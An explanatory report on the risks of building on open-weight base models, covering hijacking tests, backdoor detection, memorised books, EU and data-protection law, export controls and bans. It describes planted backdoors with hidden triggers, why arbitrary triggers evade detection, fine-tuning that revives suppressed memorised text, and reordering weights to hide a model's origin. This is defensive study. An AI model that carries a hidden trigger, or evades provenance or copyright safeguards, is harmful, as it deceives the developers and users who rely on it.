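CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of a model from another Chinese company makes it harder to treat vulnerability to hijacking as a weakness particular to Chinese models. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also withstood CAISI's own adaptive attacks longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' additional filters switched on and GLM-5.2 as downloaded weights. These setups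 match what customers get, but the results don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the models themselves.

The assessment covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but includes no search for hidden triggers. The V4 evaluation covered only capability and cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* added a censorship test, in which the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI's published work therefore provides a lot of evidence about how Chinese models perform but very little about whether they contain backdoors.

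### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A test for backdoors has to work without knowing the trigger. The method that Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026 does so for models whose weights the tester can inspect, by comparing a suspect model, S, with a reference model, R, that the tester believes is clean:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the activations in each layer of S.
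2. Fine-tune R until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to those of S.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and score each prompt x by the remaining difference, added up over the layers l: s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗᴿ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖, where h stands for a layer's activations.
4. Look for subjects with unusually high scores.

R gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most near the trigger.

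In one test, the team trained a Qwen model to answer with Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a model that had not been told about any backdoor. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotations, but on a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. This would have given a tester who had never heard of the backdoor a good clue about where to look. The actual triggers also stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models the team tested, four of which other researchers had made.

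The team also applied the method to models released by Chinese companies. In Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored higher than any of the other 517 groups, between 4.3 and 5.0 standard deviations above normal depending on the version of the score. In DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model, the same subjects ranked in the top 5 per cent, but only 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations above normal. Both signals were weaker than those from the planted backdoors.

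Chat models often handle sensitive subjects differently from pretrained checkpoints, so any company's post-training might have produced the Qwen result. To check this, the team compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 in the same way. The Chinese political subjects scored below average in Llama 2, which suggests that the difference in Qwen comes from something specific to Alibaba's post-training, but doesn't show that Alibaba intended it. Other studies had already found political censorship in Qwen, so the result is better evidence that the method works than that Qwen contains an unknown backdoor.

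The choice of reference model limits what the method can find. If the tester uses Qwen's own pretrained checkpoint, it will already contain any backdoor that entered during pretraining, and the comparison will probably miss it. A model from another family avoids this problem but gives a weaker signal. When the team used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, down from about 7 to 10.

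### Triggers that no one can guess

Activation matching still needs test prompts close to the trigger. Testers can realistically find these for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not for an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related subjects to test. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two models with arbitrary strings as triggers. They could tell from the scores that someone had tampered with how the models handled dangerous requests, but they could not identify the string.

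Testers have no practical way to find an attacker's single trigger phrase by trying every possibility. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's own output. A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 searches that output for poisoned training examples the model has memorised. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the underlying idea on their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Their own score ranked that text second, so the two methods may work better together. But neither can prove that a model has no backdoor, and an article in War on the Rocks, an American national-security publication, argues that no certification can guarantee this even for a mid-sized model.

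Developers can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding its trigger. The credential-stealing command in Zhan's experiment would fail on a machine that blocks connections to unknown servers. An attacker could also do far less through the retailer's assistant, which only writes messages to customers, than through a coding agent that can run commands and read private files.

### Whether Chinese weights are a distinct risk

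*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats CrowdStrike's study as evidence of a growing threat from Chinese open models. The title suggests intent, which CrowdStrike considered unlikely. A better argument for singling out Chinese weights is that their developers are subject to a government that already regulates what their public services may say and might secretly demand more.

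The usual reply is that no one can rule out a backdoor in any model with an undisclosed corpus, whichever country the model comes from. This is most convincing for poisoned web pages, because American and Chinese developers both scrape the public web, and an attacker who plants 250 documents there may affect either country's models. Publishing the corpus helps investigators trace a poisoned document once they know the trigger, but it doesn't make the document easy to find beforehand. A fully open model such as Apertus therefore has the same problem to a lesser degree.

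Developers in different countries have different motives for planting backdoors and face different government pressure to do so, but researchers have not found a corresponding difference in the weights. A defence contractor could reasonably avoid Qwen because it distrusts the Chinese government, but a furniture retailer has much less reason to expect anyone to use a secret trigger against it.

Of the three, only unintended behaviour is supported by direct evidence from a widely used Chinese base. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, political training created a risk in R1 that a model without such training would not have. But CrowdStrike warns that other models may have their own trigger words. It chose most of its political terms because they are sensitive in China, so a fair comparison with American models would also need terms chosen to expose their biases.

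## Memorised works and legal duties that pass to downstream developers

Text that a base model has memorised can go unnoticed for as long as a backdoor can, because the model reproduces it only in response to certain prompts. It also has legal consequences, since the Munich court treated memorised song lyrics as a copy inside the weights, and Getty lost in London because it could not claim that the weights had ever contained a copy. A downstream developer's copyright risk therefore depends a good deal on how much of other people's work the base model contains.

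### Books that open-weight models have memorised

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in 14 models, using 200 books from Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used for Llama. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book.

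That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it falls quickly. A model that gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance will reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds. In a test on a novel published after Llama's training ended, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

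Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost completely. Memorised passages covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model wrote out nearly the whole book when prompted with "Mr. and Mrs. D". Yet it had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Because the share varied so much between books, the model's average across Books3, about 0.6 per cent of passages, is of little use to any particular author.

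The Chinese models in the study had memorised less than Llama. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 3.9 per cent in an early DeepSeek model of similar size. Smaller models also generally memorise less, so the furniture retailer's eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, which the study did not include, probably holds few long passages from novels.

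Cooper and colleagues argue that under US law Llama 3.1 70B may itself be an adaptation of *Harry Potter*, or a "derivative work" in legal terms. Each download could then be an infringing distribution, and a court could order the destruction of copies. US law sets statutory damages per work, so they would depend more on how many books the model had memorised than on how many people had downloaded it.

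A downstream developer who uploads a fine-tuned Llama also distributes the passages that the base model memorised. A developer who keeps the model in-house is in a stronger legal position. Cooper and colleagues think fair use is a strong defence for a model that has memorised works but generates only non-infringing text, and a less certain defence when the model itself is the product.

### Fine-tuning that revives memorised text

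Chat assistants don't usually recite novels on request. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this still holds after fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 test books by 47 authors.

The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the models to turn each summary back into the full excerpt. A company that sells writing software might well train a model on the same task. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of excerpts from books outside the fine-tuning data, and generated 100 passages from each summary.

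Book memorisation coverage is the percentage of a book's words that fall inside a run of at least five consecutive words that the model reproduced exactly. It pools all the attempts and discounts phrases that already appeared in the summary. If the matching runs cover a total of 40,000 words in a 100,000-word novel, the score is 40%.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's books, the three models averaged 48.5 on books by 32 other authors, and the longest reproduced passages exceeded 460 consecutive words.

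The models produced less continuous text than the average suggests. Runs of five to nine words made up 77 per cent of the covered text. Runs of 50 or more words made up only 5.6 per cent, or roughly 3 per cent of a typical book. Someone without a copy of the book couldn't tell which of the 100 attempts were accurate. But the models reproduced long stretches of some popular books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

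Randomly chosen pairs of authors gave results similar to those with Murakami. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models reproduced about as much of Atwood's text as they had after training on Murakami, but very little after training on machine-written stories. The team thinks this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them again helps a model retrieve what it stored during pretraining.

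A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by fine-tuning only on works it has the right to use. However, the comparison is based on a single test book, and the experiments included nothing like customer-service transcripts. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on the retailer's transcripts should have an effect closer to that of the machine-written stories, because the transcripts were presumably never in Alibaba's corpus.

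Meta publishes both the pretrained checkpoint and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-405B, which allowed the team to follow the same books through each stage:

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Book memorisation coverage |
|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | Up to 92.0, with runs of up to 2,680 words |
| Instruction-tuned version | 10.5–24.5 |
| Instruction-tuned version, fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3 |

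Meta's post-training had suppressed the text without removing it, much as the internal signal for refusals can survive in a model that no longer refuses. Bringing the text back does not require heavy retraining. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the team used a rank-32 LoRA adapter, which is well within an ordinary downstream developer's means.

### The same passages in American and Chinese models

The three models had memorised much of the same text. Their scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher, and the words recovered from two different models overlapped almost as much as those from two sets of answers by the same model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. They found 80 of the 81 test books in Books3 or LibGen, and many of the longest recovered passages did not appear word for word in two large collections of web text. This is good circumstantial evidence that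 the developers trained on complete books, but it doesn't prove where they got them.

The DeepSeek result seems to conflict with the 3.9 per cent that Cooper and colleagues measured for *The Alchemist*. But they tested a model with 67 billion parameters, a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, and the two teams used different methods. Liu and colleagues did not test Qwen. Neither study gives downstream developers a copyright reason to prefer American weights to Chinese ones. The model's size, the book's popularity and the number of duplicates in the corpus are better guides to the risk than the nationality of the model's developer.

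### Licences, indemnities and filters

If a publisher sued the retailer over Qwen, Alibaba would not have to help the retailer. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the usual open-weight licences, including MIT, Apache 2.0 and the modified MIT licence used for Kimi, disclaim practically everything. MIT and Apache 2.0 expressly exclude any warranty that the material does not infringe other people's rights. Many closed providers, by contrast, promise to cover customers who are sued over a model's output, usually on condition that they leave the provider's filters on.

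Reed Smith adds that companies can lose an open model's built-in protection by fine-tuning it, even unintentionally. A closed provider's filter is harder to lose. In the Gemini experiments, Google's filter, which runs on Google's servers outside the model, still blocked passages from *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and other books after the team had fine-tuned the model. When a company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, its only protection is any tendency to decline that DeepSeek trained into them. The company can build its own filter, but to recognise a passage from a novel, the filter needs the novel's text for comparison.

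A filter also leaves the memorised text in the model's weights. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither filters nor "unlearning" (further training to remove the influence of particular works) can cure an infringement that took place during training, and that a court's remedy might extend to the model itself. They assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, a premise the two San Francisco rulings of June 2025 did not accept. Their argument about completed infringements applies to Alibaba rather than the retailer, which copied nothing for pretraining. Their other argument matters more to downstream developers. They argue that weights are still a copy of a work if someone can recover it from them with the right technique, even if the finished product never displays it.

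Reed Smith warns that training-data documentation may increase a company's risk if it reveals unlicensed sources, as it could under the UK's rule on importing infringing copies.

### EU duties for companies that modify a model

The AI Act puts its copyright duties on a model's provider but doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's page about them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

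Developers measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is six FLOP per parameter for each training token. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen3-8B | 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
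| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of that | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Retailer's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The retailer would have to do 800,000 times as much training, or about 12 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. Cursor, which retrained Kimi far more heavily, is a more plausible candidate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

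If a developer can neither find out nor estimate how much compute was used to train its base model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the Act classes the base as a model with systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models. A company that could not estimate Qwen3-8B's training compute would therefore face a limit 17 times lower than one that could do the calculation above.

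If a modifier crosses the threshold, its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification, not the original corpus. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more computing power on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. That reason is sensible, but computing power is a poor guide to copyright risk. The largest fine-tuning set that Liu and colleagues used held 5,736 excerpts, fewer than three million words of fiction, and training on it led models to reproduce long memorised passages from dozens of books. A developer who fine-tunes a model this way can make it much more likely to infringe than its base without taking on any of the Act's copyright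 duties.

Under one exception in the guidelines, a small company could be treated as the provider of a model that someone else developed. This applies if the developer is outside the EU and has clearly excluded the EU market, including the use of its model in products sold there, and the company puts the model into a product for that market. The company would then have to summarise training data it has never seen. Meta's Llama 4 licence probably does not trigger the exception, because it lets Europeans use products that others have built on the model. A licence that excludes the EU altogether, as some of Tencent's have, comes closer to triggering it.

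*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that providers and licensees can divide these responsibilities by contract. This is practical for a company that negotiates with its supplier, but not for one that downloads a model from Hugging Face under a standard licence. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies to enforce the Act, and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

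The retailer's clearest duty under the Act is to design its chatbot so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that this duty falls on companies that supply chatbots. It has applied to new systems since August 2026, whichever base model they use, and has nothing to do with Qwen's training data.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed personal data

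Data protection law requires more of a company that only deploys a model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The outcome depends first on whether the model is anonymous, meaning that there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data about people in the training set from it, on purpose or by accident. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation as such, and unlawful training should not affect a company that deploys it. The GDPR still covers any personal data that customers type into the product.

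A developer's claim that its model is anonymous does not prove that it is. The original developer holds most of the evidence needed to check, such as how it filtered the corpus and how well the model resists extraction. The retailer would be wise to assume that Qwen retains some personal data.

In that case the EDPB expects the deploying company to carry out an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The assessment should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough when the risk to the people whose data was used is greater. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, unlawful training also counts against it when a regulator weighs those interests against people's rights.

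A short written record might be enough for a chatbot about sofas. The engineer could note what Alibaba has disclosed about its sources, search for rulings against the company and describe any output filter she has added. A company in Milan that runs DeepSeek-R1 would have more to consider, because the Italian regulator has opened an investigation into DeepSeek, although this is not a finding of infringement. The EDPB also mentions an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

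Regulators can order a developer to delete a model if lesser measures are not enough. The order would not by itself delete copies that other companies have downloaded. The GDPR may require the developer to tell those companies about the erasure, but Alibaba, for example, has no list of who downloaded Qwen.

### Lawsuits against companies that build on a base model

At least one downstream developer has faced a lawsuit over its base model. The art website DeviantArt offers DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. Artists sued DeviantArt and Stability AI in January 2023, and in August 2024 a federal judge in California let the copyright claim against DeviantArt proceed. DeviantArt is also a defendant in the EVOX case over car photographs. The website operator in the Guangzhou Ultraman case had not trained its model either, but the court held it liable only for output.

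Most lawsuits over text generators have targeted the companies that trained them. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* reports a proposed class action over Llama, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* covers three cases against the companies behind Grok. No court or regulator appears to have penalised a company for the training data of a language model that it merely built on.

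The companies that trained the models copied the most and have the most money, so they are the obvious companies to sue. Suing a downstream developer over memorised text would also be laborious. Cooper and colleagues argue that such claims are poorly suited to class actions, because the amount of memorised text varies by book and by model. An author would have to test her own book on the particular model. Models memorise the most text from extremely popular books, whose authors can also best afford to sue.

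There is little sign that any of this affects developers' choice of base model. The lack of an indemnity is a reason to prefer a closed service to open weights, but it applies to Llama as much as to Qwen. The shift from Llama to Qwen was already well under way when Cooper and colleagues first published their measurements in May 2025.

Developers who worry about memorised books have alternatives. The Comma models use only public-domain and openly licensed text, and Cooper and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 as a control because Microsoft had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Neither is the most downloaded in any size class in Lambert and Brand's figures, though developers may have reasons unrelated to memorisation for choosing other models. The most downloaded model with 50 to 100 billion parameters is the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose pretrained checkpoint had memorised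 more of the books Cooper and colleagues tested than any other model in their study.

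## Policies meant to change which base models are used

Copyright law has had little visible influence on which base models developers choose, and most policies aimed at that choice work by other means. Governments can pay for alternatives, limit the chips or other exports used to build Chinese models, bar some buyers from using those models, or require sellers to disclose which base models their products are built on.

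### Looser copyright rules

OpenAI, like Hwang and Levine, wants the United States to declare training on copyrighted works lawful. Such a declaration would affect the first link in the chain, from law to data. It would save American developers legal costs, and some might train on more books.

A general permission probably wouldn't produce many open models, because it helps closed and open developers equally. A company that trains a better model under it still has the same commercial reasons to keep the weights private. In its proposal, OpenAI doesn't ask the companies that benefit to publish anything.

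A narrower rule might do more. Congress could reduce the extra legal risk of publishing weights by limiting damages for developers who test for memorisation and reduce it before release. Writers of very popular books, who have the best evidence of copying, would bear the cost.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed no changes to copyright law, although the president said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book. The plan endorsed open models and proposed cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and universities. It also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions.

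### Public money for open models

Funding directly affects which models exist. The ATOM Project, which Nathan Lambert started in 2025, calls for several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a laboratory with 10,000 chips would spend about $175 million a year on computing alone. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to Ai2 in August 2025, slightly less than one year of that spending. Lambert worked at Ai2 and co-wrote the adoption figures used to argue for more funding, so he is not a neutral judge of the need.

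The economic argument for subsidy is reasonable. Companies that give weights away need another source of income, such as Alibaba's cloud business or Nvidia's chips, and few have one. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a Mozilla report which found that open models process 20 per cent of tokens but earn 4 per cent of revenue.

There is also fairly good evidence that new models can win users. OpenAI's gpt-oss became the most downloaded model in two size classes within ten months, although OpenAI already had the staff, the hardware and a famous name. Hugging Face finds that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that organisations which stop updating their models lose share quickly. A grant that pays for one good model is therefore unlikely to change what developers build on for long.

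European funding has mostly been smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for European languages, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, about half of it from the EU. The whole budget is a fraction of the cost of one leading system. Switzerland's Apertus is competent but is not the most downloaded model in any size class.

South Korea chose five companies in 2025 to build competitive national models. In February 2026, three Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at once. The list measures attention more than use, but because people prefer models from their own region, a national model may do better at home than worldwide counts suggest.

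### The American rule on remote use of chips

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been going abroad to rent Nvidia chips they could not import.

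*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule requires licences and does not ban all rentals, so this estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast. A delay would also hurt some American companies, because Cursor and Harvey both built on Moonshot's Kimi models and would wait longer for a better base.

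The rule should have much less effect on the small models that most downstream developers use. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could repeat Qwen3-8B's pretraining in about seven weeks, and Alibaba could find that many chips inside China. The rule could still harm small models somewhat, because Alibaba trains them partly on the output of its larger ones. It could also encourage more of the efficient designs that earlier chip controls may have prompted.

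### China's draft export controls

China may restrict the supply of its open models itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives three tests for large models:

- training that used 10²⁶ operations;
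- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten in certain assessments, which the draft does not identify.

Qwen3-8B falls far below the first two limits. Its pretraining used about 1/58 of the computing power limit, and its parameter count is 1/250 of the parameter limit. The largest Chinese open model exceeds the parameter limit, with 2.78 trillion parameters in 2026, according to Hugging Face data cited by Chen (2026) in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

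The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and ban the export of models trained on "core data", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. A foreign developer can't tell whether a small Qwen model falls into either class, because Alibaba does not disclose its training data.

The ministries would exempt access through apps, websites and programming interfaces from the controls on large models. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling hosted services abroad but would need permission to release the weights of their strongest models. This is the reverse of what a foreign company with confidential data needs, since running a local copy is what keeps that data on its own systems.

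Beijing does not seem to want to end open releases now. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and would exempt technology that is already public. A separate duty to register certain transfers, including licences for overseas use, took effect on the day of the proposal. Stan quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and may release models openly.

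But Reuters reported in July that officials had also discussed tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which would restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply. That seems the right reading of the draft, since its consultation closed only on 15 November. The furniture retailer would keep the Qwen weights it has already downloaded, but it can't count on getting newer ones.

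### Bans on using Chinese models

Bans affect which of the available models people adopt. They differ in whether they cover a company's app, its weights, or everything built from those weights.

| Measure | Who it binds | What it covers | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Processing of Italian users' data by the chatbot | Not covered |
| Microsoft's internal rule, disclosed May 2025 | Microsoft's employees | DeepSeek's app | Not covered; Microsoft's cloud service offered R1 |
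| US Department of Homeland Security order, July 2026 | 102 federal civilian agencies | Buying and using DeepSeek products | Covered |
| US listing of Alibaba as a Chinese military company, June 2026 | Mainly the Defense Department, in its purchasing | Dealings with Alibaba | Unclear for free weights |

The Homeland Security order, issued on 24 July and published in October, is the broadest on derivatives. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, agencies must remove both DeepSeek's own products and third-party products developed using its technology. An agency that wants an exception must justify it in writing within 60 days.

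The department's published reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. It cited DeepSeek's servers in China, possible access by Chinese authorities and security flaws in the iPhone app. None of these affects an American contractor that runs the weights on its own machines. The department also warned of malware and other flaws, which could in principle apply to the weights, but no one has publicly documented a backdoor in them.

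The order's immediate effect may be small. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes that there was no public sign of federal agencies using DeepSeek before the order. The order may have a larger effect through suppliers. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think it could influence software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells one product to both agencies and private customers has a good reason to avoid DeepSeek for all of them, because maintaining two versions costs more.

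The order does not mention Qwen, the base that far more developers use. Alibaba was added to the military list on 8 June (Holland & Knight, 2026), but this does not stop private companies from downloading its models. In June, Reuters reported that the administration had delayed adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (*US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms*, Aaj News, 2026). That list restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm, so adding DeepSeek would mainly affect its ability to make models.

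Companies that no ban covers can still face political pressure. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbot, and its chief executive has called the model "fast and cheap". In April 2026, the two House committees investigating Chinese models wrote to Airbnb to ask about its use of them.

A wider ban would hurt companies that need a very large open model. Chen reports that in five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one always had at least 754 billion. Companies that need only a small model would lose less, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all offer capable ones.

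### How an agency could find an undeclared base

Enforcement starts with suppliers' own reports. Under the 2018 law that Homeland Security used, a contractor that finds a banned product in its work must report it within three business days, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). But a contractor may not know that its model is based on DeepSeek if it bought the model from a firm that had fine-tuned someone else's repackaged copy, since whoever repackaged it may have removed the DeepSeek name.

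Agencies could require every seller to name the exact base model and version, which would burden honest sellers very little. Agencies could also ask for a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can confirm which base model a separate adapter uses, but it can't confirm the base after full fine-tuning or merging, because those change the weights.

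A tester with access to both sets of weights can compare them directly. Treat each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the suspect model's list and the possible base's:

cos(W₀, W) = (W₀ · W) / (‖W₀‖ ‖W‖)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. If fine-tuning adds a change one tenth as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the score is 1/√1.01, about 0.995. Two unrelated random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices typically score within a few ten-thousandths of zero. Although real weights are not random, the gap is usually large enough to make an ordinary derivative obvious.

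Someone who wants to hide which base model they used can defeat this simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. Changes to the architecture also make the results harder to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model on Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between summary statistics of the two models' layers. Huawei denied the accusation.

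Most sellers will not hand over their weights, so an agency would often have to rely on their models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that does this. The researchers gave a suspect model and its possible parent the same prompts and counted how often both chose the same next token. They checked whether this agreement was significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with unrelated models. On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs the test flagged really were parent and derivative, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives.

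Those results are good for research but risky for procurement, because the share of accusations that are correct depends on how common derivatives are among the products tested. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 products, of which 100 use DeepSeek, with a test that catches 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. The test would correctly flag 85 products and wrongly flag 99. The agency should therefore demand the weights or training records for a flagged product before deciding whether to ban it.

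The published test also covered only models with up to four billion parameters. A much larger and heavily retrained model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, might pass it. A product that adds its own instructions or blocks unusual prompts would be harder to test.

Distillation makes the use of a model hard to define as well as detect. If a company fine-tuned Llama on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, comparing weights would identify Llama as the base, but the product would arguably have been "developed using" DeepSeek. If the Homeland Security order covers such products, agencies have no reliable way to enforce it against them, because examples of R1's reasoning circulate freely and leave no fixed mark in the weights of models trained on them.

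Before buying a product, an agency could audit it for political slant, insecure code and obedience to hidden instructions, and restrict what it can access, whatever base model it was built on. This acts on the last link, from adoption to traits, and would also catch faults in American derivatives. An audit costs more than reading a declaration, and the buyer must repeat it after each update. It would also miss a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, which is the best argument for excluding some suppliers from defence or intelligence work.

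### Security risk, safeguard or ordinary dependence

People who favour restrictions worry more about the Chinese government's power over developers than about any fault found so far. Some also object to the licences. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises a Tencent licence that forbids uses which disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, and warns that Chinese courts would decide any dispute. It proposes neutral courts and common licensing standards. Its criticism is strong for licences like Tencent's but weak for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose standard Apache and MIT licences contain no such clause.

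Defenders of open weights answer that a company can run the models without sending data anywhere, test them and change what it dislikes. Microsoft did roughly this with DeepSeek. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, but that the company had been able to examine and modify the open model. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for openness, accepts that this safeguard is incomplete. It argues that without the training data and code, users may be unable to audit or secure a model fully, and that they inherit the original developer's decisions by default.

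The two sides are partly discussing different risks. Control over the weights helps with worries about data and political refusals, but much less with hidden triggers, and it doesn't guarantee that the developer will release another model next year.

Governments elsewhere may see relying on an American base model as much the same dependence as relying on a Chinese one. Meta's licence barred European developers from using its multimodal Llama models, and a future American government could restrict exports of weights, as China now proposes to do. Hugging Face describes South Korea's and Switzerland's programmes as part of a wider effort to run models on domestic hardware and adapt them under national law. Building a national model from scratch is the most expensive way to reduce this dependence. Singapore has taken a cheaper approach, building versions of SEA-LION on both Qwen and Gemma so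 that its developers can continue with one if they lose access to new releases of the other.
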